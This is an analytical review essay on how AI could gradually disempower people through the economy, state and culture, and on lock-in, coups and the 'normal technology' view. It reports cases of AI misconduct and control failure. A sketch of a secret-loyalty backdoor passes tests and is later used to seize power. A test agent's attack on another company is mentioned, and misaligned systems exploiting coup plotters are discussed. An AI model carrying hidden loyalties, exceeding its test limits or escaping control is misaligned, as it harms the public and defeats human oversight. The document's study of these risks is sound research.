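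Oil states vary far more than the theory predicts. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services rapidly, and deaths among children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also uses the comparison with oil, is therefore wrong to include Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

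Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat bought support with welfare, and those who felt safe kept the money. Their explanation rescues part of the theory, since people may have power over their rulers even if nobody needs their labour. Drago and Laine think that AI would remove this power as well, because a state with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones could detect and suppress most uprisings. They also doubt that concessions won by threats would last after the threat was gone.

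Norway is a more encouraging example. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 for each inhabitant, and the country is still a democracy. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest and capable officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. On that evidence, established democracies have a good chance of surviving a shift to AI revenue, if AI does not first weaken the kind of institutions that protected Norway.

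*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxing the output of AI systems early, before governments lose interest in their citizens. The tax might pay for a basic income, but the government would then rely on the companies that run AI for its revenue, which is the danger raised in the comparison with oil. Norway's example suggests that a government's constitution matters more than how early it starts collecting such money.

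### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, the ideas, stories and customs that people pass on. People steer it deliberately when they decide what to read, teach or condemn. Culture has also needed human minds to carry it, which has limited how harmful it can become, because a custom that quickly kills everyone who follows it dies out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, could grow only by finding converts or adopting children, and almost none are left.

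AI can already write, compose music and keep people company. If it also chose what people see, and AI systems increasingly learnt from one another's output, ideas could spread without passing through anyone's mind. An idea's survival would then no longer depend on the welfare of the people who hold it. Ideas that harm people could spread among AI systems, or among people if AI became very good at exploiting their weaknesses.

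*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment starts with culture. People form their values through culture and use those values to govern everything else, so a distorted culture would lead to bad policies, which would speed up AI adoption and distort the culture further. The paper says social media algorithms have already changed election results and eroded trust in this way. Researchers still disagree about how large those effects were, so the example supports the argument less strongly than it seems to.

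But being able to make persuasive material cheaply helps both sides. If AI made excellent films for almost nothing, a group that wanted people to keep control could make them as well as anyone else, without needing most of the world's computers. The drift in culture would be serious only if people gave most of their attention to material made for some other purpose, or stopped caring about control.

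### How drift in one system weakens the others

When one institution fails people, they usually turn to another. They can use culture and the state to correct the economy, for example. In Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, reports of children working in mills and mines shocked the public, and Parliament restricted child labor even though the owners profited from it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that such corrections become less likely if all three drift together. Suppose companies that employ hardly anyone come to earn most of a country's income. They can spend heavily on lobbying and the media. Ministers hesitate to restrict companies that pay most of the country's taxes, and the software that advises ministers comes from the same companies. Voters hear from their AI assistants that the arrangement works well, and in many ways it does. Each institution is now a weaker check on the others,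 although none has changed enough by itself to cause alarm.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a reason why governments might not react in time. In its scenario, set around 2049, politicians rush from one visible emergency to the next, rescuing industries as they collapse, and nobody deals with the slow decline in people's share of economic life. Elections still take place, but representatives mostly approve recommendations from AI systems, so the real decisions have already been made. Governments do often neglect slow problems such as ageing populations, but Sahoo's timetable is speculation.

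In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The people who lose work to AI may be skilled professionals, who are better at organising. He also expects the European Union to cushion job losses better than the United States, and China's government to keep tighter control of AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as "global and permanent" as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

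Jedlička is right that the account leaves out much of politics. But the machine-breakers lost, and he admits that their direct impact was often short-lived, so his examples show that people will resist but not that they will win. He also suggests that people whose jobs depend on AI companies could join the owners in defending the new order, though he finds it equally plausible that those who lost out would organise against them. An alliance between these workers and the owners would be one of the social forces he says the account omits, and it would push towards disempowerment.

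Both sides underestimate how much timing matters. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. But that would take far more capable machines than the ones that first put many people out of work, so there could be years when people had both strong reasons to resist and the means to do so.

### Poorer in influence or poor in everything

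Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well but have little effect on what the economy produces | They cannot afford food, land or energy |
| State | It provides good services, but citizens cannot influence or understand its decisions | It treats people as an obstacle and no longer protects their lives or property |
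| Culture | People enjoy plenty of art and company but no longer shape the ideas that matter | Ideas that seriously harm people spread unchecked |

Losses of both kinds can occur in a growing economy. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which workers whom AI can replace become poorer in absolute terms as output rises. Since total output is higher, taxes on those who gain could leave every group of workers better off than before. Whether people end up destitute then depends on political decisions, and therefore on how much influence they have kept.

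People could lose influence even while the payments they receive are rising. Suppose people receive a basic income worth 30 out of a national income of 100. The basic income grows by 2% a year and the economy by 10%. After 20 years, people receive about 45 out of 673. They have about 50% more to spend, but their share of national income has fallen from 30% to less than 7%. If AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity as fast as the economy grows, people will be able to buy much less of both than before.

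One remedy would be to tie the payment to total income from capital. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that the owners of capital would have reason to lobby against this and argue for slower increases. People who depended on the payment would have to overcome that opposition repeatedly, with less influence each time.

Owning capital would give people more security than living on a payment, because a government can cut a payment in any budget. But ownership is only as safe as the courts and police that enforce it. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode. A landowner whose estate has become a prime site for data centres might hold legal title and still lose the land to compulsory purchase.

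### Which steps need very capable AI

Only some steps of the argument require that machines soon do nearly everything better than people, but many people dismiss the whole argument because they doubt this will happen.

| Step | AI it would require |
|---|---|
| People let AI shape what they write, buy and decide | Existing systems |
| AI supplies much of their news, entertainment and company | Existing systems or slightly better ones |
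| Pay falls in particular occupations | Systems that do those jobs more cheaply |
| Labour's share of income falls to a small fraction | Systems, including robots, that do nearly all work more cheaply, including newly invented kinds |
| Rulers can do without officials, police and soldiers | Systems that can govern and use force with almost no human help |
| The economy can run without people | Systems that can also mine, build and repair everything they need |

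*Who's in Charge?* (2026) explains how gradual disempowerment could begin before AI can replace anyone entirely. People are likely to compete with others who use AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If reporters who let an assistant choose their stories and angles produce three times as much as those who don't, newspapers will hire the faster ones. If the assistant's choices differ from those the reporters would have made, the news will drift away from what people value, even though every article has a human author. Employment figures would not show this change, because nobody has lost a job to a machine.

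The early steps alone could fall well short of disempowerment. People who rely on an assistant can still vote, strike and refuse to pay taxes, and the government still needs them. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear depends on the last three rows of the table, especially on rulers who can use force without other people's help. The early steps matter mainly because they might leave people less able or willing to prevent the later ones.

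### From lost influence to catastrophe

The final claim, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, has the least support. People could lose nearly all their influence and still live long and comfortable lives. This would be a catastrophe only if their situation then got much worse, or if losing influence is itself a catastrophe.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the paper favourably in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people probably would not survive for long. He reasons that machines could do more productive work with the land, energy and materials that people use, and that nobody with power would have a reason to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people might become unable to sustain themselves.

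Disempowered people might still survive, because supporting them could take only a small share of a much larger economy. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone today's average income. Competition might not eliminate that spending. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One spends 1% of its output on its people and grows by 9.9% a year, while the other invests that money instead and grows by 10%. After a century, the second country's economy is only about 10% larger. So people could survive if they kept a small part of the world's wealth, or if someone with such a part cared about them.

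The calculation covers what people consume but not the environment they need. If the most profitable use of the Earth made it too hot for people, protecting them would mean giving up that use everywhere, which could cost far more than 1%. In Critch's story, too, the companies keep people supplied with cheap goods but still use up their oxygen. Extinction therefore seems more likely to come as a side effect of what machines do than from someone refusing to pay for people's food.

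Another possibility is that somebody remains in charge. A commenter on LessWrong, responding to *Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that how well society serves people depends on their labour, but expects power to end up with a few humans, or with AI systems that have harmful goals of their own, rather than be lost by everyone. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores a similar danger, in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. This resembles the second branch of Kaczynski's argument, in which a small elite controls the machines. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition would push the elite, too, to leave its decisions to AI. That is plausible while several elites compete, but a single group without rivals could keep making its own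 decisions.

Drago and Laine's case for acting does not depend on human extinction. When a reader of their announcement of *The Intelligence Curse* complained that they had left extinction out, the reply was that the case holds on "merely catastrophic risks". On this view, mass poverty under a few rulers would be reason enough to act, even if humanity survived.

Kulveit and colleagues hold that humanity could live comfortably and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, if it had permanently lost control of its future. Some people would hardly mind, since they have little influence over world affairs now and might gladly exchange it for health and leisure. Others would regard permanent powerlessness as a tragedy however pleasant life was, much as they would pity an adult whose kind guardian made every decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that any verdict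 on this question involves moral judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

It also sets a demanding condition, because surviving people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI need not lead to either. A country might rely on machines for almost everything, regret it after thirty years and slowly take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to show that the loss would be irreversible as well as large. Their account of institutions drifting together gives reason to think recovery would be hard, but not that it would be impossible.

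## Lock-in and whether dependence could be undone

Handing a country's work to machines could be an expensive mistake even if the country took the work back after thirty years. If it could never take the work back, every later generation would have to live with the mistake too. The philosopher Toby Ord includes permanence in his definition of existential catastrophe, which *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Those futures might contain no people, no civilisation, or a civilisation with little or no value.

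Permanence alone does not make a change harmful. The eradication of smallpox is probably permanent, and nobody wants to reverse it. A reversible arrangement can still do great harm, since a thirty-year tyranny could kill millions of people without ending humanity's prospects.

### The yearly chance of reversal

Hardly anything is strictly irreversible, so it helps to ask how likely an arrangement is to end in a given year. If that chance is r every year, the arrangement lasts at least n years with probability (1 − r)ⁿ.

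| Yearly chance of reversal | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An arrangement with a 0.01% chance of changing each year is a clear case of lock-in, and one with a 2% chance is not. The chance can be low because people can't change the arrangement, or because those who could change it never will. The philosopher William MacAskill stresses the second possibility in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. For example, subjects have no more hope of change under a ruler who could step down but never will than under one who can't.

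All three arrangements in the table would probably survive their first ten years, so a decade's experience would do little to tell them apart. People might discover a lock-in only when it was too late to do much about it. The table assumes that the chance stays constant, but a war could raise it, and rulers could use their first years in power to lower it.

### How AI could keep an institution's goals fixed

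Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this might be the most important century in history, considered lock-in a weak point of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his main discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in more detail that institutions run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

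MacAskill illustrates their argument with a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, gives it control of police and military machines, and stores copies of it in many places. The systems that do the daily work learn and change, so the power reloads the original AGI to check that their goals have stayed the same. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The plan depends on exact copying, error correction, rulers who do not age, and no rival being strong enough to overthrow the institution.

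Computers can copy a file exactly, which nobody can do with a tradition or a statesman's judgement. But exact copying also preserves mistakes. If training gave the AGI goals slightly different from those in the constitution, the institution would be locked into goals its founders hadn't chosen.

Error correction works by comparing copies. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the institution follows the majority and repairs the odd one out. It goes wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance is about 0.001%. So an institution could be far more durable than its parts, but only if the copies fail independently. A flaw shared by all the copies, or a saboteur with access to all of them, would defeat the method. Comparing copies also can't settle how an old goal applies to a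 new situation. If James Madison could be consulted about the internet, for example, someone would first have to explain it to him, and his ruling might depend on who explained it.

Ageing makes lock-in harder because rulers die and their successors often want something else. Spain held free elections nineteen months after Franco's death. An AGI would not age, and MacAskill thinks people might also stop ageing or copy their minds onto computers. He imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That regime might be less stable than it sounds, because every copy would start with Stalin's wish to be in charge and his readiness to kill colleagues. A ruler who lived for ever might also eventually change his mind, unless he used technology to make his beliefs permanent, as MacAskill fears some people would.

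An institution that never changed from within could still lose a war. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel had earlier defined an AGI's values as locked in if they never change and the AGI is the single highest decision-maker in the world, which rules out rivals. MacAskill thinks one dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI, because rapid progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If none does, he thinks defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody else. He admits that past defensive advantages, such as castles, were temporary, but expects new weapons to stop appearing once there is nothing left to invent. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and good engineering can't make up for it if it is wrong.

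Competition threatens an institution that wants to stay in power, but it reinforces dependence on AI, because any one firm or state that gave up AI would be at a disadvantage against its rivals, as in Critch's production web. Dependence might therefore last longest in a world where nobody is in charge.

### When leaving costs too much

A bad arrangement can last because people would lose too much by leaving it, because they don't want to leave, or because someone stops them. An EA Forum entry describes a similar division by Ord, who sorts dystopias by whether none, most or some of their inhabitants want them.

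Dependence can last even if nobody wants it, when leaving is too hard. Lost skills are one obstacle. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, after ships had acquired satellite navigation, and started again in 2015 because of worries about attacks on the satellite system. Bringing the skill back was fairly easy, since the textbooks and some people who knew it were still around. The loss of a fallback system can be harder to repair. In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters that could have served as a backup to satellite navigation. Replacing a network like that takes money and years of construction.

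A third problem arises when decisions become too complex to audit, and it makes the other two worse. A hospital that wants its doctors to read scans again needs doctors who can do it, but doctors learn by reading scans, and the software now reads them all. The hospital also has to judge whether the change would be worthwhile, which is hard if nobody can tell which of the software's decisions were wrong. Having a person approve each decision may not help much. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post by someone who works on lock-in, cites evidence that people "in the loop" tend to defer to the system.

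People can still judge many systems by their results. They can notice that patients a program declared healthy have cancer, even if they can't follow the program's reasoning. This is much harder when the results take decades to appear, as with a school curriculum, or when nobody is trying an alternative.

Waiting can make leaving unattractive even to people who would gain from it in the long run. Suppose a system does harm worth 3 a year, and leaving it costs 10 at the start plus 2 for each year it has been used. A government that looks ten years ahead expects to save 30 by leaving, so it will leave during the first ten years but not afterwards, when the cost exceeds 30. After 20 years, leaving would cost 50 but still save 300 over the following century. A more patient government could leave even then, or spread the cost by replacing one service at a time. High costs alone therefore do not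 seem enough to bring the yearly chance of reversal close to 0.01%.

People also don't have to abandon a system to change it. A city can't do without running water, but it can replace the company that supplies it. Kaczynski inferred that people would have to accept all the machines' decisions because turning the machines off would be suicide. That doesn't follow, because people might keep the machines on and change what the machines do. Dependence becomes lock-in only if people lose that option too. They might lose it because competitors would ruin anyone who changed the machines, or because nobody could tell which change would help. They might also no longer want to change anything.

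### Opinions that come back as evidence

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study how people and language models could entrench each other's beliefs. Models learn from what people write, people pick up opinions from the models, and later models learn from those people.

In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes measurements that contain random errors and also consults an AI adviser, which bases its estimate on everyone's opinions. When the adviser repeats a person's opinion back to her, she mistakes it for independent confirmation. She becomes more confident, the adviser learns from her increased confidence, and the process repeats.

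Whether the group finds the truth depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the adviser gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the adviser's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. If the product is below 1, earlier opinions lose influence as they are repeated, and the group finds the truth. If it is 1.1, an early measurement counts for about 117 times as much after passing between the people and the adviser fifty times, and its errors outweigh whatever people measure later. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just over 0.1.

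Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold, the group will never settle on exactly the right answer. Their proof does not establish that the error will be large, and the early errors of 100 people may largely cancel out. The basic model also leaves out conversations among the people and any evidence the AI gathers. Qiu and colleagues say that tailoring a model to each user would only shrink the echo chamber, but their own formula makes the threshold much harder to reach with one user, because at least one side would have to trust the other more than itself.

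They also ran a simulation in which 100 agents held opinions on questions from a Reddit debating forum. An authority combined the agents' opinions and reported the result back to them. The small language model GPT-4.1 Nano played both the agents and the authority. The agents had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. On all four questions, their opinions gathered near one end of the scale. The simulation shows that such a loop can narrow opinion, but people might behave quite differently.

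The evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in people's messages, focusing on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They expected variety to fall over time, and to fall faster whenever a newly trained version of a model replaced an old one.

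The results were mixed. On the main measure, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could test, but other things may have changed at the same time. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not. They say they aren't certain why variety dropped, call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. Even a clear drop would be weak evidence of lock-in, because someone who stops asking about abortion hasn't necessarily changed her mind about it or become harder to persuade.

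MacAskill describes a more deliberate form of lock-in, in which people might make the moral views of their time permanent by choosing the values of the AI systems they create and, eventually, of their children. Slave-owners with that power could have raised generations who never objected to slavery. Locking in values this way would require much better control over what minds come to value than anyone has now.

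### Rule by a small group

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. Machines could replace soldiers who might refuse orders, as troops did in the Moscow coup of 1991. A head of state might openly demand AI systems loyal to him alone, or someone might secretly train such loyalty into systems that everybody uses. A few people might also have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at hacking or military planning.

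*Here Are The Pathways* sketches how a secret loyalty might work. Someone with access to the training process gives a popular AI system the hidden aim of helping him in political decisions. The system passes its tests because the aim affects its behaviour only in particular circumstances. Once it is running critical infrastructure, he uses it to take power and then to watch for organised dissent. Researchers have already trained language models to have hidden behaviours that are hard to detect in normal use, but a coup would require far more than that.

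Any hostile party in this case is human, because the machines do what the people controlling them want. But such a coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and could not easily use people to control them.

One objection to the idea of lock-in is that earlier regimes also expected to last forever, but fell. The usual answer is that those regimes needed people's cooperation, and loyal machines would make it unnecessary.

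This answer explains only some of the failures. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and the Soviet Union broke up after its own leader had begun to reform it. Loyal machines would not have prevented either, so Finnveden and colleagues' argument also needs goals that stay fixed and no strong rivals. But rulers have sometimes destroyed a way of life permanently without AI. MacAskill cites the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209 that killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

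A group could gain a permanent hold on power in stages. MacAskill suggests that rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, and then another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Their rule could last forever only if their risk of losing power shrinks fast enough from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, but they will eventually fall. If it starts at 10% and halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never falling.

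Rulers have always had reason to try this, yet few dictatorships have lasted the seventy years that make up the first three periods. MacAskill's argument therefore works only if AI gives rulers means their predecessors lacked. Dependence on AI could supply some of those means in advance if a country had already automated its police, ministries and army to save money.

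## The view that dependence is ordinary and societies will correct it

Kaczynski wrote that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Much the same is already true of electricity. A rich country that lost power for a month would run short of clean water, food and medicine, and few of its people could explain how a transformer works, let alone repair one. They also take medicines whose chemistry they don't understand and eat food from supply chains that nobody designed as a whole. Yet power engineers and chemists do not rule them. On this view, dependence on AI will be similar. It will sometimes be dangerous, and people will correct it when it does harm.

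Societies have often corrected their mistakes without much foresight. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to millions of Texans, and more than 200 people died. After a similar but smaller failure in 2011, investigators had recommended that power plants protect their equipment against cold. Texas made this compulsory only after the 2021 storm, ten years late, but it corrected the mistake without giving up electricity.

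Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the best-known defence of this view, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it will change society at the pace of earlier technologies and that people can and should stay in control of it. They also count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

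### What makes older dependence safe

Redundancy is one safeguard. Hospitals keep generators, and a town that loses one power station can draw on others. Redundancy is easier with AI in one respect, because a firm can replace its language model with a rival's far more easily than a city can replace its grid. But backups help only if they don't all fail together. Rival models are trained on much the same text by similar methods, so a hospital that switched models might keep making the same errors. Doctors who still read scans themselves would be a better backup, but the hospital would have to pay to keep them in practice even in years when it didn't need the backup.

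Liability is another corrective pressure. If an electrical transformer explodes, investigators can usually find out why, and the manufacturer can expect a lawsuit. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pressure on self-driving car companies. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence after worse safety results and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four or five companies are a small sample, and Waymo had other advantages, but the pattern suggests that a careless firm can lose its business.

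Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this has not worked for social media. When a car crashes, people know what happened and whom to blame. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Dependence on AI looks more like social media than like car crashes. Doctors' skill at reading scans would fade over years and across thousands of hospitals, with no single event to investigate. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, markets and courts would correct this kind of harm badly.

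Older systems also have people who can repair them. An engineer can trace a power cut to a failed part and replace it. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a large language model, so developers retrain it and test whether the bad behaviour has gone, although they can also go back to an earlier version. The shortage of people who can still do the work without AI could also spread well beyond hospitals. Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* points out that any company that automates its routine work may lose its training ground for young employees.

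A more basic problem with the comparison to electricity is that electricity doesn't make decisions. Professionals do, so they are a closer match. Most patients can't check a doctor's judgement, and most defendants can't check a lawyer's, but they can get a second opinion, and a professional who betrays them may lose the right to practise. Doctors also need other people's money, food and goodwill. AI companies face some of these pressures. The comparison holds as long as the companies control their systems and someone outside the companies can tell good advice from bad. Outsiders are less likely to be able to do that if AI also does the checking.

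### Slow diffusion and layered control

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development and adoption of products, and they expect these later stages to take decades. Factories gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had moved power to individual machines, rearranged buildings around the production line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

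Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly "predicted" what doctors already knew.

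Slow change gives people time to notice problems and makes a sudden collapse of employment unlikely. It is much less of an answer to gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Electrification suggests how the dependence would arise. A factory owner who had only swapped a steam engine for an electric one could have swapped it back, but one who had rebuilt the whole factory around electric motors would have had to rebuild it again. The changes that finally make a technology profitable also make it expensive to give up. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects more generally that Narayanan and Kapoor cannot infer from gradual effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

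Their account of control is more useful here. They reject the idea of having a person approve every decision, since that person will either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

- audits before and during use
- alarms that call in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly
- limits on what each system can reach
- actions that people can undo
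- circuit breakers, like those that regulators extended after automated trading helped cause the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010

They predict that people will spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, and that firms will mostly want this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This would preserve some of the competence that Kaczynski thought people would lose. But the essay explicitly excludes military AI. The most serious steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument depend on rulers who can use force without soldiers, so the essay does not cover the case where correction would matter most.

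Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent threat. They argue that the important thing is power over one's surroundings, which people have always increased with tools. To someone from the distant past, a modern person with a computer would seem superintelligent. They therefore think AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI, who will rarely be at a disadvantage. They acknowledge that chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program.

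This reply answers some stories of takeover, but it does little to address worries about dependence. The person with AI in this comparison is powerful only while the AI is available and does what the person wants. And if other work comes to resemble chess, people will contribute little to the partnership.

### What changed in 2026

Better models do not by themselves refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology, because the thesis is about how slowly capabilities turn into effects. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned readers who were persuaded by a disappointing model that they might have misunderstood the thesis.

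In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that across models released over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them 30% of the time. A firm could safely automate work with the first kind of agent but not the second. Small failure rates also compound. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step process right 95% of the time, the whole process succeeds only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

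Other claims now look weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not strictly refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that people often give to charity willingly. But they made the prediction to illustrate a broader belief that skilled people are close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, and the result counts against that belief.

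They had also argued that a system that takes instructions too literally would fail in minor settings long before anyone trusted it with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would soon be sent back for repair. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but the failure was a real attack on another company, so testing can prevent disasters only if the tests are contained.

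Narayanan has become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In 2025 O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quoted him as saying that it would follow the pattern of slow diffusion. In his 2026 talk he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which he said recursive self-improvement might cause. He still denied that anything achieved in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and his colleagues have some evidence that the discontinuity has not happened yet. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that when they had AI agents write research papers on open-ended problems, expert reviewers rejected the results.

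The prediction that firms will hesitate to give up control is harder to assess. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who told a group of Nobel laureates that in 2026 people were "voluntarily handing over control to AI, with no escape required". That is one observer's impression, but Narayanan shares some of the worry. He warns against using agents as black boxes and describes a "dependence spiral" in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He also says that AI owning and running companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI did what people wanted.

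So Narayanan and Kulveit agree on more than the word "normal" suggests. They differ mainly over whether people will prevent such a world, and Narayanan says prevention will take hard political work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They were answering Thompson (2026), who accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers might justify stopping companies from releasing some models. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for AI to spread slowly. But they think restrictions would help for only a few months, until similar models became widely available, and they point out that people beat the early internet worms with better software and faster repairs,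 without restricting computers.

They also admit that governments' efforts at resilience have been "underwhelming", which they blame partly on the US government's difficulty in getting ordinary things done. By November 2026, Kapoor and his co-authors were calling resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk and saying that institutions needed serious reform. They now argue for what societies could do, but give much less reason to expect that societies will do it.

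### Jedlička's case for resistance

Jedlička offers a different reason to expect correction, namely that people will fight. He finds corrective feedback missing from both Kasirzadeh's scenario and Kulveit and colleagues'. To supply it, he describes several social mechanisms that could redirect AI, though most of them could also deepen dependence.

| Mechanism | How it could limit dependence | How it could deepen it |
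|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People who see AI as a threat resist before it harms them | People who think AI is inevitable see no point in resisting |
| Mobilisation | Workers who lose out organise against AI | Workers whose jobs rely on AI organise to defend it |
| Path dependence | An early law or standard keeps an industry on a safer course | Early choices become too expensive to reverse |
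| Differences between countries | Some countries keep alternatives alive | Cautious countries fall behind and copy the others |
| Attachment and reactance | People who feel that AI limits their freedom push back | People who have bonded with AI refuse to give it up |

Interpretation matters most in his argument. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Marx's predictions of class conflict similarly gave political movements ideas for pursuing it. Beliefs about AI could also change what happens, whether or not they are accurate. Calling AI normal is itself an interpretation. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats the word as a rhetorical choice and speaks for those who would rather refuse AI than adjust to it.

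Reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat, might lead people to rebel against software that watches and instructs them. But people can also become attached to machines. Jedlička cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children living with robots that couldn't speak bonded with them within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. He expects robots that can talk to have a stronger effect. The same technology could therefore produce both fierce opponents and devoted users, and he thinks the two groups might clash.

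He calls his main idea the "social singularity". Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold beyond which AI transforms everything. The social singularity is the point at which people's expectation of that threshold becomes powerful enough to change how companies develop AI, or how governments and others use and control it. It could come first and prevent the technological singularity, for example if the prospect of superintelligence frightened governments into banning it.

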